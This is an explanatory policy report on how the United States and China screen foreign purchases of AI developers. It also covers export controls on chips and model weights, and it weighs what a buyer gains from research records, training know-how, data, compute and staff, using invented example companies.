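# Why governments control who may own AI companies

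## How governments review the sale of a company

Investment screening is a government's review of foreign investments on security grounds. The reviewing body can clear an investment, attach conditions to it or block it, and often it can also make a buyer give up a company it already owns. Most such systems are recent. Over three decades, the number of countries with a working screening system rose from five to 24 among OECD members (mostly rich countries) and five other states, according to the OECD's *The Relationship between FDI Screening and Merger Control Reviews* (2023). (FDI is foreign direct investment.) By 2026 all 27 members of the European Union had passed screening laws, as Financier Worldwide's *What national security review can learn from merger control* notes.

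Governments now apply these powers to AI developers, the companies that build AI models or the systems that run on them. China, for example, reversed Meta's purchase of Manus, which makes AI agents. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, describes this as probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in the Chinese AI sector.

### What an AI developer has to sell

An AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Each weight sets how strongly one part of the model's calculation affects another, and large models have many billions of them. The weights start as random values. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly give the model a stretch of text, have it predict what comes next, measure the error, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce that error. This process is repeated an enormous number of times. The developer then usually trains the model further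 on examples of good answers and on tasks whose results a person or program can grade.

All of this takes compute, meaning the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run models. A large training run can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Answering one question with the finished model takes far less, and anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's help. But the weights do not include the training data, the training code or the people who wrote it, so buying a copy of a model is quite different from buying the company that made it.

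### Four ways to buy into a start-up

Lintel, an invented American start-up with forty staff, trains models to write control software for factory robots. Vasa, an invented foreign manufacturer, wants to buy part of the company.

Vasa might buy only the source code of one product. That would be an asset sale, the sale of separate items without the organisation that made them. American reviewers have authority over foreign control of a "U.S. business", and the examples in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions that are covered control transactions* do not treat software alone as a business. They do treat software sold with customer lists, trademarks and web domains as one. In another example, a maker of industrial equipment stopped production a week before selling nearly all its assets. The sale still counted as the purchase of a business because the buyer acquired the firm's employees,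 know-how and customer relationships. By the same reasoning, the sale of a copy of Lintel's weights alone would probably not be reviewable as a takeover, even if the model were highly capable.

Or Vasa could buy all of Lintel's shares. This brings a change of control: afterwards a different company can direct Lintel's decisions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Control* defines control as the power to decide important matters in a company, "whether or not exercised". Those matters include:

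- closing or moving research facilities
- choosing new lines of business
- setting the rules for non-public technical information
- appointing or dismissing employees who have access to sensitive technology.

The deal would still be subject to review if Lintel kept its American directors, because Vasa could replace them. A temporary promise by Vasa not to use its control would not exempt the deal either. A foreign company that buys half the voting shares comes under review even if it agrees by contract not to vote them for ten years.

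Control does not require a minimum shareholding. A foreign fund with seven percent of the votes has control if it can also terminate the company's significant contracts, and an investor with nine percent has control if it can veto the dismissal of senior executives. An investor with 13 percent does not have control if its only other rights are one seat on a seven-member board and standard minority protections.

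Suppose Vasa takes exactly that: 13 percent and one seat. It cannot direct Lintel, but its nominee will attend the meetings at which the directors discuss research. A 2018 law, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act, extended American review to such minority stakes where the target works with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Covered investment*, any one of these rights is enough:

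- access to important technical information that is not public
- a board seat, an observer's seat or the right to nominate a director
- a say, beyond voting shares, in decisions about the sensitive technology, data or infrastructure.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Material nonpublic technical information* gives the example of an investor who learns only that a company has finished a prototype, with no technical details. That investor has not gained access to such information. Whether Lintel's work counts as "critical technology" depends largely on the American export-control lists. If its work appears on none of them, and it holds no sensitive data and runs no critical infrastructure, this part of the rules does not cover Vasa's minority stake, even with a board seat.

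Last, if Lintel had listed its shares, Vasa could buy seven percent of them on the open market purely as an investment. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions that are not covered investments* uses almost this case as its example of a stake that needs no review. Vasa would lose the exemption as soon as it negotiated the right to appoint a director, because its holding would no longer be passive under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Solely for the purpose of passive investment*.

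### Why merger review does not settle the matter

Most rich countries already had a competition authority, which reviews takeovers to see whether they will leave customers with less choice or higher prices. Vasa makes machines and Lintel makes software for them, so the two do not compete, and an authority might well clear the deal quickly. It might never see the deal, because most OECD countries use turnover to decide which mergers companies must report, and a young AI company can have valuable research and hardly any sales.

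What Vasa could do after the purchase, and for whom, is a separate question. Screening systems pick out deals by other features. The OECD groups these under the asset (its sector, location or technology), the buyer (its nationality or state ownership) and the transaction (whether it brings control or another significant stake). The OECD's *National security considerations in competition enforcement* (2026) concludes that where competition authorities cannot express a security concern as an effect on competition, governments or specialised bodies have to assess it.

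Competition and national security reviews sometimes share a concern, such as dependence on a single supplier. They can also conflict. If only a direct rival can rescue an insolvent arms maker, the rescue may harm competition but help national defence.

### From filing to forced sale

A screening usually begins when the parties file a description of the deal. In the United States, they file with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury. Filing is voluntary for most deals but mandatory for certain deals involving critical technologies and for some that give a foreign government a substantial interest.

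Companies have a reason to file even when they don't have to, because clearance gives the deal a "safe harbor" from later review except in limited circumstances. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), the committee can review an unfiled deal at any time on its own initiative.

The committee then assesses the risk. Its test has three parts, which CFIUS defines as follows:

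- threat: the intent and capability of the foreign buyer to harm national security
- vulnerability: how far the nature of the American business leaves national security open to harm
- consequence: the effects that could reasonably follow if the buyer exploited the vulnerability.

The threat from Vasa depends on who owns it, which armed forces it supplies and what its home government can order it to do. Lintel creates a vulnerability if its models could steer military drones as well as factory robots, or if weapons plants already run its software. The consequence might be better drones for a rival army in the first case and sabotaged plants in the second. The risk would be lower if the buyer were a friendly country's pension fund, which could pose little threat, or if a hostile buyer bought a bakery chain, which would give it little to exploit.

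Any condition the committee imposes must rest on such an analysis, supported by credible evidence, and on a finding that other laws do not deal with the risk adequately. These requirements give the decision a structure but leave much to judgement, because the rules do not define "national security". The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) records that when a commenter pointed out the gap, the Treasury did not add a definition. It referred instead to the statute's list of factors and to Congress's view that the committee should not weigh the national interest where no security issue arises.

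If the committee finds a risk, it first looks for mitigation, meaning conditions under which the deal can go ahead. Recent examples in Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) include advance approval for visits by foreign nationals, limits on who may serve in certain posts, and proxy agreements, under which the foreign owner keeps its shares but an approved outsider exercises its governance rights. Vasa might thus own Lintel but have no say in its research. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether such terms work, since governments almost always keep them confidential.

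When no conditions would resolve the government's concerns, many parties withdraw from the deal. If they persist, the government can prohibit the deal, or order the buyer to sell if the purchase has already closed. An order to sell can come years after the purchase. In 2025, the US president ordered the Chinese buyer of Jupiter Systems, an American maker of audiovisual equipment, to sell the company, which it had bought in 2020.

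### The American and Chinese systems compared

China has a comparable system. Its present form dates from 18 January 2021, when the *Measures for Security Review of Foreign Investments* (2020) took effect. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's planning agency, issued the measures.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | CFIUS clears deals or sets conditions; only the President can prohibit | An office within the NDRC, under the joint lead of the NDRC and the Ministry of Commerce, does all three |
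| What counts as control | Power to decide important matters, at any shareholding | Half the equity, or a smaller stake with major influence over board or shareholder votes, or other major influence over business decisions, staff, finances or technology |
| Time limits | 45 days of review, 45 of investigation, 15 for the President | 15 working days to decide whether to review, 30 for an ordinary review, 60 for a special one |
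| What becomes public | The President must announce a decision; filings stay confidential | Written notice to the parties; no duty to publish |

The Chinese office is less of a single decision-maker than the table suggests. *Investing In... 2026* (Hu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism that works by consensus and may involve other ministries, such as defence or industry, depending on the sector. In Washington, nine heads of departments and offices sit on the committee, and cases they cannot resolve go to the president.

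The two systems treat control similarly. English versions of the Chinese text differ on whether exactly half the equity is enough for control. The version in UNCTAD's *Investment Laws Navigator*, a United Nations database, has "more than 50%". The difference matters little, because influence over staff or technology is enough, whatever the size of the stake.

The larger differences are in scope. China requires a filing before any foreign investor gains control of a company in a listed sector that bears on national security, and the investor may not proceed until the office has decided. The listed sectors include "key technologies" and important information technology. The Chinese rules have no equivalent to the American list of information and board rights for minority stakes without control, but they cover any foreign investment that may affect national security, and they explicitly include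 purchases of assets as well as shares. A Chinese Lintel that sold only its weights might therefore face a review that an American Lintel would escape. China's rules also cover deals between foreigners outside the country if the target owns Chinese companies or assets, though Hu and colleagues found that such deals seldom led to a formal review.

Both timetables add up to 105 days, but the American total is in calendar days (about 15 weeks) and the Chinese total is in working days (at least 21 weeks). Either review can take longer. The Chinese office can extend a special review without a stated limit, and time that the parties spend supplying extra documents does not count toward the total. An American investigation can run 15 days longer in extraordinary circumstances, and parties often withdraw and file again, which restarts the timetable. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*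 (2026) advises companies to expect a full American filing, including preparation, to add three and a half to five months to a deal.

Outsiders learn little about the reasoning behind either system's decisions. CFIUS will not confirm or deny that it has received a particular filing, so a case it settles without the President may never become public unless the companies disclose it. The Chinese office does not publicise filings either, and its rules set out no test like the American one of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Companies can consult the office beforehand, but according to Dechert it gives them no opinion, formal or informal.

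### Export controls

An export control is a rule requiring permission to send goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. It applies to the transfer, whoever owns the company. If Lintel emails its source code to Vasa under a licence agreement, without any sale of shares, the transfer is a matter for the export authorities. But if Vasa buys all of Lintel's shares and leaves the code, computers and staff where they are, there may be no export to license, even though Vasa can now decide what Lintel builds next.

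A single deal can need both investment clearance and export permission. CFIUS asks parties to list the other security authorities that apply to them, including the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, and warns that those authorities may take longer than it does. Zhou writes that Chinese regulators may examine whether a company needs prior approval to send AI models, algorithms, source code or training methods abroad, and that clearance of the investment does not settle this. The Chinese government has since gained wider powers over trade under a revised law that took effect on 1 March 2026. Caixin Global's *China Revises Foreign Trade Law to Include National Security* (2025) reports that the law allows the government to restrict or ban exports linked to activities that endanger the country's "sovereignty, security or development interests", and to bar shippers and agents from helping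 anyone evade those controls.

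## What the buyer of an AI developer acquires

If Vasa buys Lintel, it has a working model for factory robots on the day the deal closes. The security case against such a sale rests mainly on the models that Lintel would have made afterwards. It runs as follows:

1. A trained model ages quickly, because rivals release better ones within months.
2. The capacity to make the next model lasts much longer. This development capacity consists of a developer's staff, methods, data, computing power and plans.
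3. A change of control moves that capacity to the new owner as a working whole.

If all this is true, a country loses more when a foreign rival buys one of its AI developers than when the rival steals a model. A stolen model soon falls behind, and the developer is still at home working on a better one, whereas a rival that buys the developer also owns the models it builds next.

There is strong evidence that models become outdated quickly. It is much less certain that a sale transfers all of a developer's capacity, because staff can resign and American law bars some owners from using some compute.

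### The American list of 2024

The fullest official list of what a foreign buyer might learn from an AI developer dates from October 2024. Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, known as NSM-25, told CFIUS to consider, "as appropriate", whether a deal would give a foreign actor access to proprietary information on:

- AI training techniques
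- algorithmic improvements, meaning changes of method that get more out of the same compute
- hardware advances
- "critical technical artifacts"
- any other insights into how to create powerful AI systems and use them effectively.

A critical technical artifact is information that would "substantially lower the costs of recreating, attaining, or using" an AI model's capabilities for anyone but the developer. The information is usually about one model or a group of related models. With current methods, the weights always qualify, and the training data and code sometimes do. The definition also allows for other artifacts in case future AI works differently.

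The artifacts mostly concern existing models, while the techniques and improvements concern future ones. If Vasa offered to leave Lintel's weights with an American trustee and take only the rest of the company, that would address only one item on the list.

The instruction covered only information, but elsewhere the memorandum called technical talent and computational power key drivers of AI progress. It credited much of the American industry's success to scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs who had moved to the United States. It also listed "investment schemes", along with research collaborations, insiders and cyber espionage, among the methods foreign competitors had used to collect American scientific insights.

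President Trump rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum's public text contains no instruction to CFIUS, but the committee can still consider everything on the old list under its usual test of threat, vulnerability and consequence.

### Present models

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale called the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Between February 2024 and mid-2026, the lead changed hands 17 times and the median leader held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted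 a year*.

Some of those changes are too small to mean much. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 points and took the record from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which had 161.7, but the margin of error on each score is about three points either way. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year, far more than that margin, since September 2024. That month OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Progress may since have sped up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, above what the earlier trend predicted.

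A leading model's abilities may stay scarce for less than a year. The o1 model set a record score of 142.7 in December 2024, and ten months later Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small and cheap models, scored 143.0. GPT-5 set a record of 150 in August 2025, and by June 2026 anyone could download GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that scored 152. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises research which found that the price of a given level of AI performance is also falling, and faster than prices did for any other transformative technology.

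This evidence is limited because it only compares models with one another. An overtaken model keeps its original abilities, which are still enough for some purposes. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before the model's release. A hostile government with its own copy that spring could have used such flaws before anyone repaired them. For that kind of attack, having the model's weights for a few months might be more useful than owning the company for years.

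American export rules no longer single out model weights. A rule of January 2025 would have given the weights of some models a separate export classification. The Commerce Department announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally removed the classification in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Other export controls may still apply to a transfer, but the government probably has to rely more on investment screening when someone seeks the weights by buying the developer.

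### Research plans and failed experiments

A developer's plans include the methods it means to try next, the training runs for which it has reserved chips, and a record of what it has tried without success. Outsiders see almost none of this, since a company that releases a model shows only what worked.

An AI developer's research records are expensive to produce. Epoch AI estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only a minority of that went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments and unreleased models. A copy of a released model contains few of the lessons from that spending, but a buyer of the company would also get the research records.

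American trade-secret law has long treated failed research as commercially valuable. Almost every American state has adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law whose official comment extends protection to the results of costly research proving that a process will not work, because a competitor could profit from them. Suppose Lintel tested 20 ways of teaching a model to grip soft objects, at $1 million each, and two worked. A rival that learned the two successful methods could imitate Lintel's current product. If it also learned the other 18 results, it could start its next project without spending up to $18 million on the same mistakes.

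Plans also become outdated, though more slowly than products. A failed idea can start to work when models grow or chips improve, and a team that trusts an old negative result too much may miss this. The people who ran the experiment usually know how far to trust its result, so the notebooks are worth more if the buyer also retains those people.

### Training know-how

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) uses more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 to separate the effect of better training methods from the effect of more compute. It estimates that better methods halved the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

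On that estimate, if a method needs an amount of compute *C* today, its successors will need *C* × 2^(−*t*/8) after *t* months, or about 0.35 *C* after a year. A developer whose methods were a year ahead could therefore train an equally good model with roughly a third of its rival's chips. If the true halving time is 14 months, it would need 55 percent of them.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think that much of this past progress is public. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the best-known innovations of the period, and found that those innovations together explained less than a tenfold gain. Most of the gain they could account for came from replacing an older network design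 with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the model. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, so a buyer can use it without acquiring a company.

Developers have since published less. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method, and cites both competition and safety as reasons. The omitted items are much like those on the list that CFIUS received the following year. This secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to know what the withheld methods are worth, and most available measurements cover the period when companies published more.

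#### Knowledge that documents do not capture

Some know-how is not written down, even when nobody is hiding it. Sociologists call this tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people pass on by working together.

The classic study, *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), examines how several British laboratories tried in the early 1970s to copy a new kind of carbon dioxide laser, the TEA laser, from a Canadian defence laboratory. Collins interviewed the scientists and traced where each had learned what they knew. None of them built a working laser from written sources alone, or with advice from a go-between who had not built one. Those who succeeded had been in contact with people who had a working laser, and often needed that contact to last for some time. The scientists who gave advice could not have written down everything that mattered, because they did not know which of their habits mattered.

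In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) drew on the history of nuclear programmes and interviews with weapons designers. They concluded that if countries stopped designing these weapons and trained no successors, the skill would partly disappear, and a later programme would have to reinvent much of it. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from its spies, but did not test its own copy until 1949, four years after the first American test.

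Neither case fully applies to AI. Training code runs the same way wherever someone copies it, whereas a laser has to be built from parts that vary slightly between workshops. Chat logs, error reports and records of training runs also capture far more of a software team's daily work than any laboratory notebook did. The remaining tacit knowledge is mostly judgement, such as when to abandon a training run or which small-scale result will hold at large scale.

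Recent experience suggests that a capable rival can rediscover unpublished training methods fairly quickly. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 without publishing how it had trained the model. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, which scores 139.7 on Epoch AI's index. The o1 preview scores 135.8, and the full version, released five weeks before R1, scores 142.7. DeepSeek therefore passed the preview in about four months without owning any part of OpenAI.

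The DeepSeek episode weakens the claim that know-how outlasts models by years but doesn't refute it, because DeepSeek already had an experienced team and its own methods. The episode fits the view that development capacity is what counts, but it also suggests that a country with several good developers of its own has less to gain from buying another. The purchase would matter most to a buyer that has money and chips but no team that has trained a leading model.

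AI systems could eventually acquire some of this experience, and a copy of the weights would then include more of the know-how. In July 2026, however, Epoch AI reported little evidence of such learning in a test where models played a complex board game repeatedly and tried to learn from their mistakes. For now, a company's staff seem to accumulate experience in a way that its models do not.

### Data

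NSM-25 listed the growth of training data sets among the causes of recent AI progress, but it treated the data as critical only "in some cases". That qualification makes sense because much of the data is public text, which any developer can collect.

The way a developer selects its training data is less public than the raw data. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) kept the training recipe fixed and varied only how they filtered a huge collection of web pages. The best filter used a small model to score each page for quality. A language model trained on the result beat the previous best open-data model by 6.6 percentage points on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, while using 40 percent less compute. Much of the improvement came from better filtering, since both models learned largely from material that anyone could download.

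Other data exist only inside a company. Lintel might have millions of recordings of robots dropping things, along with its engineers' notes on the causes. A developer of coding tools learns which suggestions its customers accept, and keeps learning as long as they remain customers. Companies also build large sets of practice tasks with automatic graders to train reasoning models. A thief could copy all of this once, but an owner would also get whatever the company adds later.

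The buyer may not get all of the developer's data. Publishers that license their archives to a developer can require the contract to end if control of the developer changes, and privacy law may limit what the buyer can do with customers' records. Customers can also leave if they distrust the buyer. A weapons manufacturer that used Lintel's software would have good reason to leave after a foreign takeover, and if it did, Lintel would lose the data as well as the revenue.

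### Compute contracts and the owner's nationality

Developers often rent their chips from data-centre operators on contracts that run for several years. Whether those contracts continue after a sale depends first on the form of the sale. If Vasa buys Lintel's shares, Lintel is still the customer and doesn't have to transfer the contract, so the operator can object only if the contract has a change-of-control clause. If Vasa buys Lintel's assets instead, Lintel must assign the contract to Vasa, which usually requires the operator's consent.

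Bogaart and colleagues estimate that newly added AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, so a contract that secures an early place in the queue for new chips can be worth more than the chips already running under it. They also report that about 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. A Chinese company might see buying a foreign developer as a way around that shortage.

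American export law largely prevents this outside the United States, because its licence rules depend on who owns the customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, states the rule for physical chips in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). An exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a company, wherever it is located, if that company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. If a Chinese group bought a Singapore developer whose ownership had never triggered this requirement, the developer's next order of chips would need a licence, even if its staff and premises stayed the same.

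Until November 2026, a company with a Chinese or similarly restricted parent could often rent chips that it could not buy. A rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of that gap. According to Morrison Foerster, it requires a licence to send covered chips to any data centre that the exporter knows will supply significant compute to such a company. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, would reach that threshold, far fewer than a leading developer needs for its training runs.

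The details matter for a company that changes hands:

- The threshold applies to linked data centres taken together, so a customer can't avoid it by spreading its work over several connected sites.
- The rule also covers a later change in how a data centre uses its chips. An operator that imported them for a Singaporean customer could need a new licence once that customer had a Chinese parent.
- Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

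Ownership also affects paperwork. A rule published in January (Federal Register, 2026) requires applicants for certain chip export licences to list every remote user whose ultimate parent is in China, Russia, Iran or any of five other places.

None of this clearly covers computers inside the United States. BIS (2026) says the November rule is meant to stop companies from getting around American restrictions through data centres in third countries, and export controls generally apply once something crosses a border. A Chinese buyer of an American developer might therefore still be able to use the developer's chips in Virginia. To prevent that, the government would have to block the sale or attach conditions to it.

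An American owner can improve a developer's access to chips. The November rule introduced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempted qualifying users with an American parent. So a Malaysian developer might find it easier to get chips after an American company bought it.

The claim that a sale transfers all of an AI company's development capacity is therefore weakest for compute. A Swedish buyer would probably keep nearly all of the company's compute, while a Chinese buyer could lose most of the part located outside the United States.

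### Researcher networks

Researchers also learn from people outside their company. They know who is good at what and which rumours to believe, and they recruit former colleagues. The laser builders Collins studied got their knowledge through such contacts, so a laboratory's success depended partly on whom its members knew.

Medicine provides better numbers. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. Because the deaths were unrelated to the co-authors' own abilities, the drop is a fair estimate of how much a leading scientist contributes to their colleagues' output.

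A loss of 5 to 8 percent is modest for each collaborator, but a leading researcher has many of them. The figure comes from academic biology, where teams are small and publish their results. Colleagues in a company that keeps its methods secret may depend on each other more, because they cannot read about the work elsewhere.

A buyer can own a file of weights outright, but it has access to a network of contacts only through the employees who have them. Those employees may lose contacts if people outside the company distrust the new owner. An American team with a Chinese or Russian parent could lose invitations and many of its job applicants. Under a friendly buyer the team might gain both, especially if the buyer offers more compute or higher pay. A buyer that mainly wants the people can try to hire them without buying the company.

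### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how the parts of the argument fit together. The companies and numbers are illustrative, except for the first rate of progress, 14 points a year, which Epoch AI measured for the best models.

Developer A leads its country. Its present score counts as zero, and it gains 14 points a year. Its foreign rival B gains 10 points a year. C, the runner-up in A's country, is three points behind A today and gains 12 a year.

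Suppose B steals a copy of A's model. B is now also at zero, and after a year at its own pace it reaches 10. A has reached 14 by then, so A's country leads by four points.

If B buys A and keeps it working at the same pace, B will have a model at 14 after a year. The best developer left in A's country will be C, which will have climbed from −3 to 9, so A's country will trail by five points.

The two outcomes differ by nine points, or about eight months of progress at A's pace. Only four of those points come from B's improvement from 10 to 14. The other five come from the home country's loss of A, which lowers its best result from A's 14 to C's 9. A sale could therefore hurt the home country even if the buyer managed A badly. If B ruined A completely and continued at its own pace from A's old model, it would reach 10 and remain one point ahead of C.

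The gap also widens with time. After two years, A's country would lead by eight points if B had copied the model but trail by seven if B had bought the company, a difference of 15 points.

Several assumptions drive these results:

- **The strength of the runner-up.** If C were level with A and just as fast, the two countries would be tied a year after the sale. A country with many good developers risks less when it lets one go.
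- **How often B can copy.** If B could steal A's latest model every six months, A would never lead by more than two points. Controls on ownership would then protect rather little.
- **What a copy does for research.** Developers increasingly use their own models to write code and run experiments. Stewart notes that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has soared. If A's model raised B's own pace from 10 to 12, A's lead after a year would shrink from four points to two.
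- **Whether the buyer keeps the chips.** A Chinese B that lost A's foreign data centres would probably not sustain 14 points a year.

Given the margins of error on real scores, an observer might hardly notice a four-point lead, and a lead on a general index is weak evidence of an advantage in any particular military use. The example, which is not a forecast, mostly shows that the harm from a sale depends on which other developers remain in the country, and this can't be determined from the buyer's identity or the company's value.

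### When the staff leave

A buyer can purchase a company's shares, but its employees can resign, and many do after a takeover. In *Predictable Exodus*, Kim (2018) used American census records that link workers to employers to follow the staff of high-tech start-ups bought by larger companies. About 33 percent of the acquired workers left within a year, compared with about 12 percent of similar workers whom the same kinds of companies had hired in the ordinary way.

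Kim's explanation is that ordinary recruits choose their employer, while most acquired workers have no say in who buys them. Acquired workers who seemed to prefer start-ups to large firms were the most likely to leave. Acquired workers who left were also more likely than other leavers to found companies, many of which competed with the buyer.

These results count against the idea that a change of control transfers all of a developer's capacity to the buyer. To see how much they change the example, suppose that A's four-point advantage over B in yearly pace depends entirely on A's staff, and shrinks in proportion to the share who leave. Suppose also that C's pace rises in proportion to the share of A's staff who join it, and would match A's old pace if they all did.

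| What A's staff do after the sale | B after a year | C after a year | A's home country |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stay | 14 | 9 | trails by 5 |
| A third leave the field | 12.7 | 9 | trails by 3.7 |
| A third join C | 12.7 | 9.7 | trails by 3 |
| All join C | 10 | 11 | leads by 1 |

If employees leave at the rate Kim found, the home country still ends up behind. Even if every employee moved to C, the home country would lead by one point, compared with four after a theft alone. The lead would be smaller because B would start from A's model, while C would start three points behind it.

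It is doubtful that the buyer's loss is proportional to the number of people who leave. A handful of people may be responsible for much of a developer's progress, and if they are among those who leave, the loss could be far greater than a third. But a buyer knows who they are and can make most of the purchase price conditional on their staying. Kim's figures cover deals inside the United States by buyers with ordinary commercial aims. A foreign government that wanted the knowledge badly enough might pay far more to keep people, or settle for having them train its own staff for a year. The laser study suggests that people pass on tacit knowledge by working together for a period, and two-thirds of Kim's acquired workers stayed at least a year.

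Departing staff help their home country only if they are free to use their knowledge there. California, where several of the largest American AI developers have their headquarters, generally refuses to enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. A's researchers could start work at C the day after they left, but they would have to leave behind the code, the data and the records of failed experiments, which would belong to B.

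## AI leadership as a security goal in American and Chinese strategy

Since 2017, China and the United States have each adopted strategies that treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security, and each has given other countries' ambitions as a reason. Both have rejected the narrower view that a government should worry only about a few dangerous uses of AI, such as guiding missiles, and let companies sell everything else to whomever they like. A country that loses its best AI developer may fall behind a rival, but this harms its security only if security depends on being ahead.

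### China's plan of 2017

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. In the plan, as translated by the China specialists at DigiChina (*Full Translation*, 2017), the State Council calls AI "a new focus of international competition". It says the major developed countries are pursuing AI to raise their competitiveness and protect their security, and concludes that China must make AI a national strategy too.

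The plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. By then its core AI industry was to exceed 1 trillion yuan a year, about $150 billion at the time.

The State Council acknowledged that China ranked second in the world for AI papers and patents but lacked major original results in basic theory, algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few leading researchers. China therefore had reason to buy foreign AI developers as well as to keep its own.

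*From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) notes that Chinese technology giants invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. The government's plan left companies to choose which technologies to develop, while the state took charge of planning, support, regulation and security.

### Military-civil fusion

The plan also called for civilian and military researchers to share resources and adopt each other's results. This is part of a wider policy, military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in 2015. The policy is meant to let the armed forces use civilian research, talent and production, and to let industry use military research.

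Military-civil fusion makes it harder for a foreign government reviewing a sale to tell a commercial buyer from a military one. If Vasa were Chinese, its assurance that it only makes factory robots would count for little in Washington. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that American officials often mistake an ambition for something China has already achieved. That is a fair warning against assuming that every Chinese company already works for the army, but a company with no military ties today may still have to hand over its technology if the state demands it.

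### American strategies from 2021 to 2026

The United States reached a similar position through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, led the 15-member commission. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which introduced the commission's final report in 2021, they wrote that America "must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". They judged China already a peer in many areas of AI and took seriously its ambition to overtake the United States within a decade.

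Most of their remedies aimed to build up domestic capacity. They proposed $40 billion for AI research, perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, an academy for government technologists and easier immigration for skilled workers. They called the rare people who make AI breakthroughs the "holy grail" of the competition, and buyers of AI developers hope to get such people too.

Under President Trump the stated goal became dominance. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with his statement that "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" is a national security imperative. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) summarises the measures, which include stricter enforcement of chip export controls, more intelligence on foreign AI projects, and support for open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

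A government can encourage companies to give models away and still restrict who may buy the companies, because an open-weight release gives foreigners a model without the team that built it. The release may also lead them to build on American technology.

The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (December 2025) lists five "core, vital national interests". One is that American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, should "drive the world forward". The other four concern regions of the world or the American economy. The strategy is more modest than the Action Plan about American power in general. It rejects global domination as an American aim, but it also rules out letting any other nation become "so dominant that it could threaten our interests".

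The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) followed in August. It was the first document an administration had published under that title since 1995 (Willrich, 2026, *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy*). The strategy states that leadership in science and technology "is itself a national security objective".

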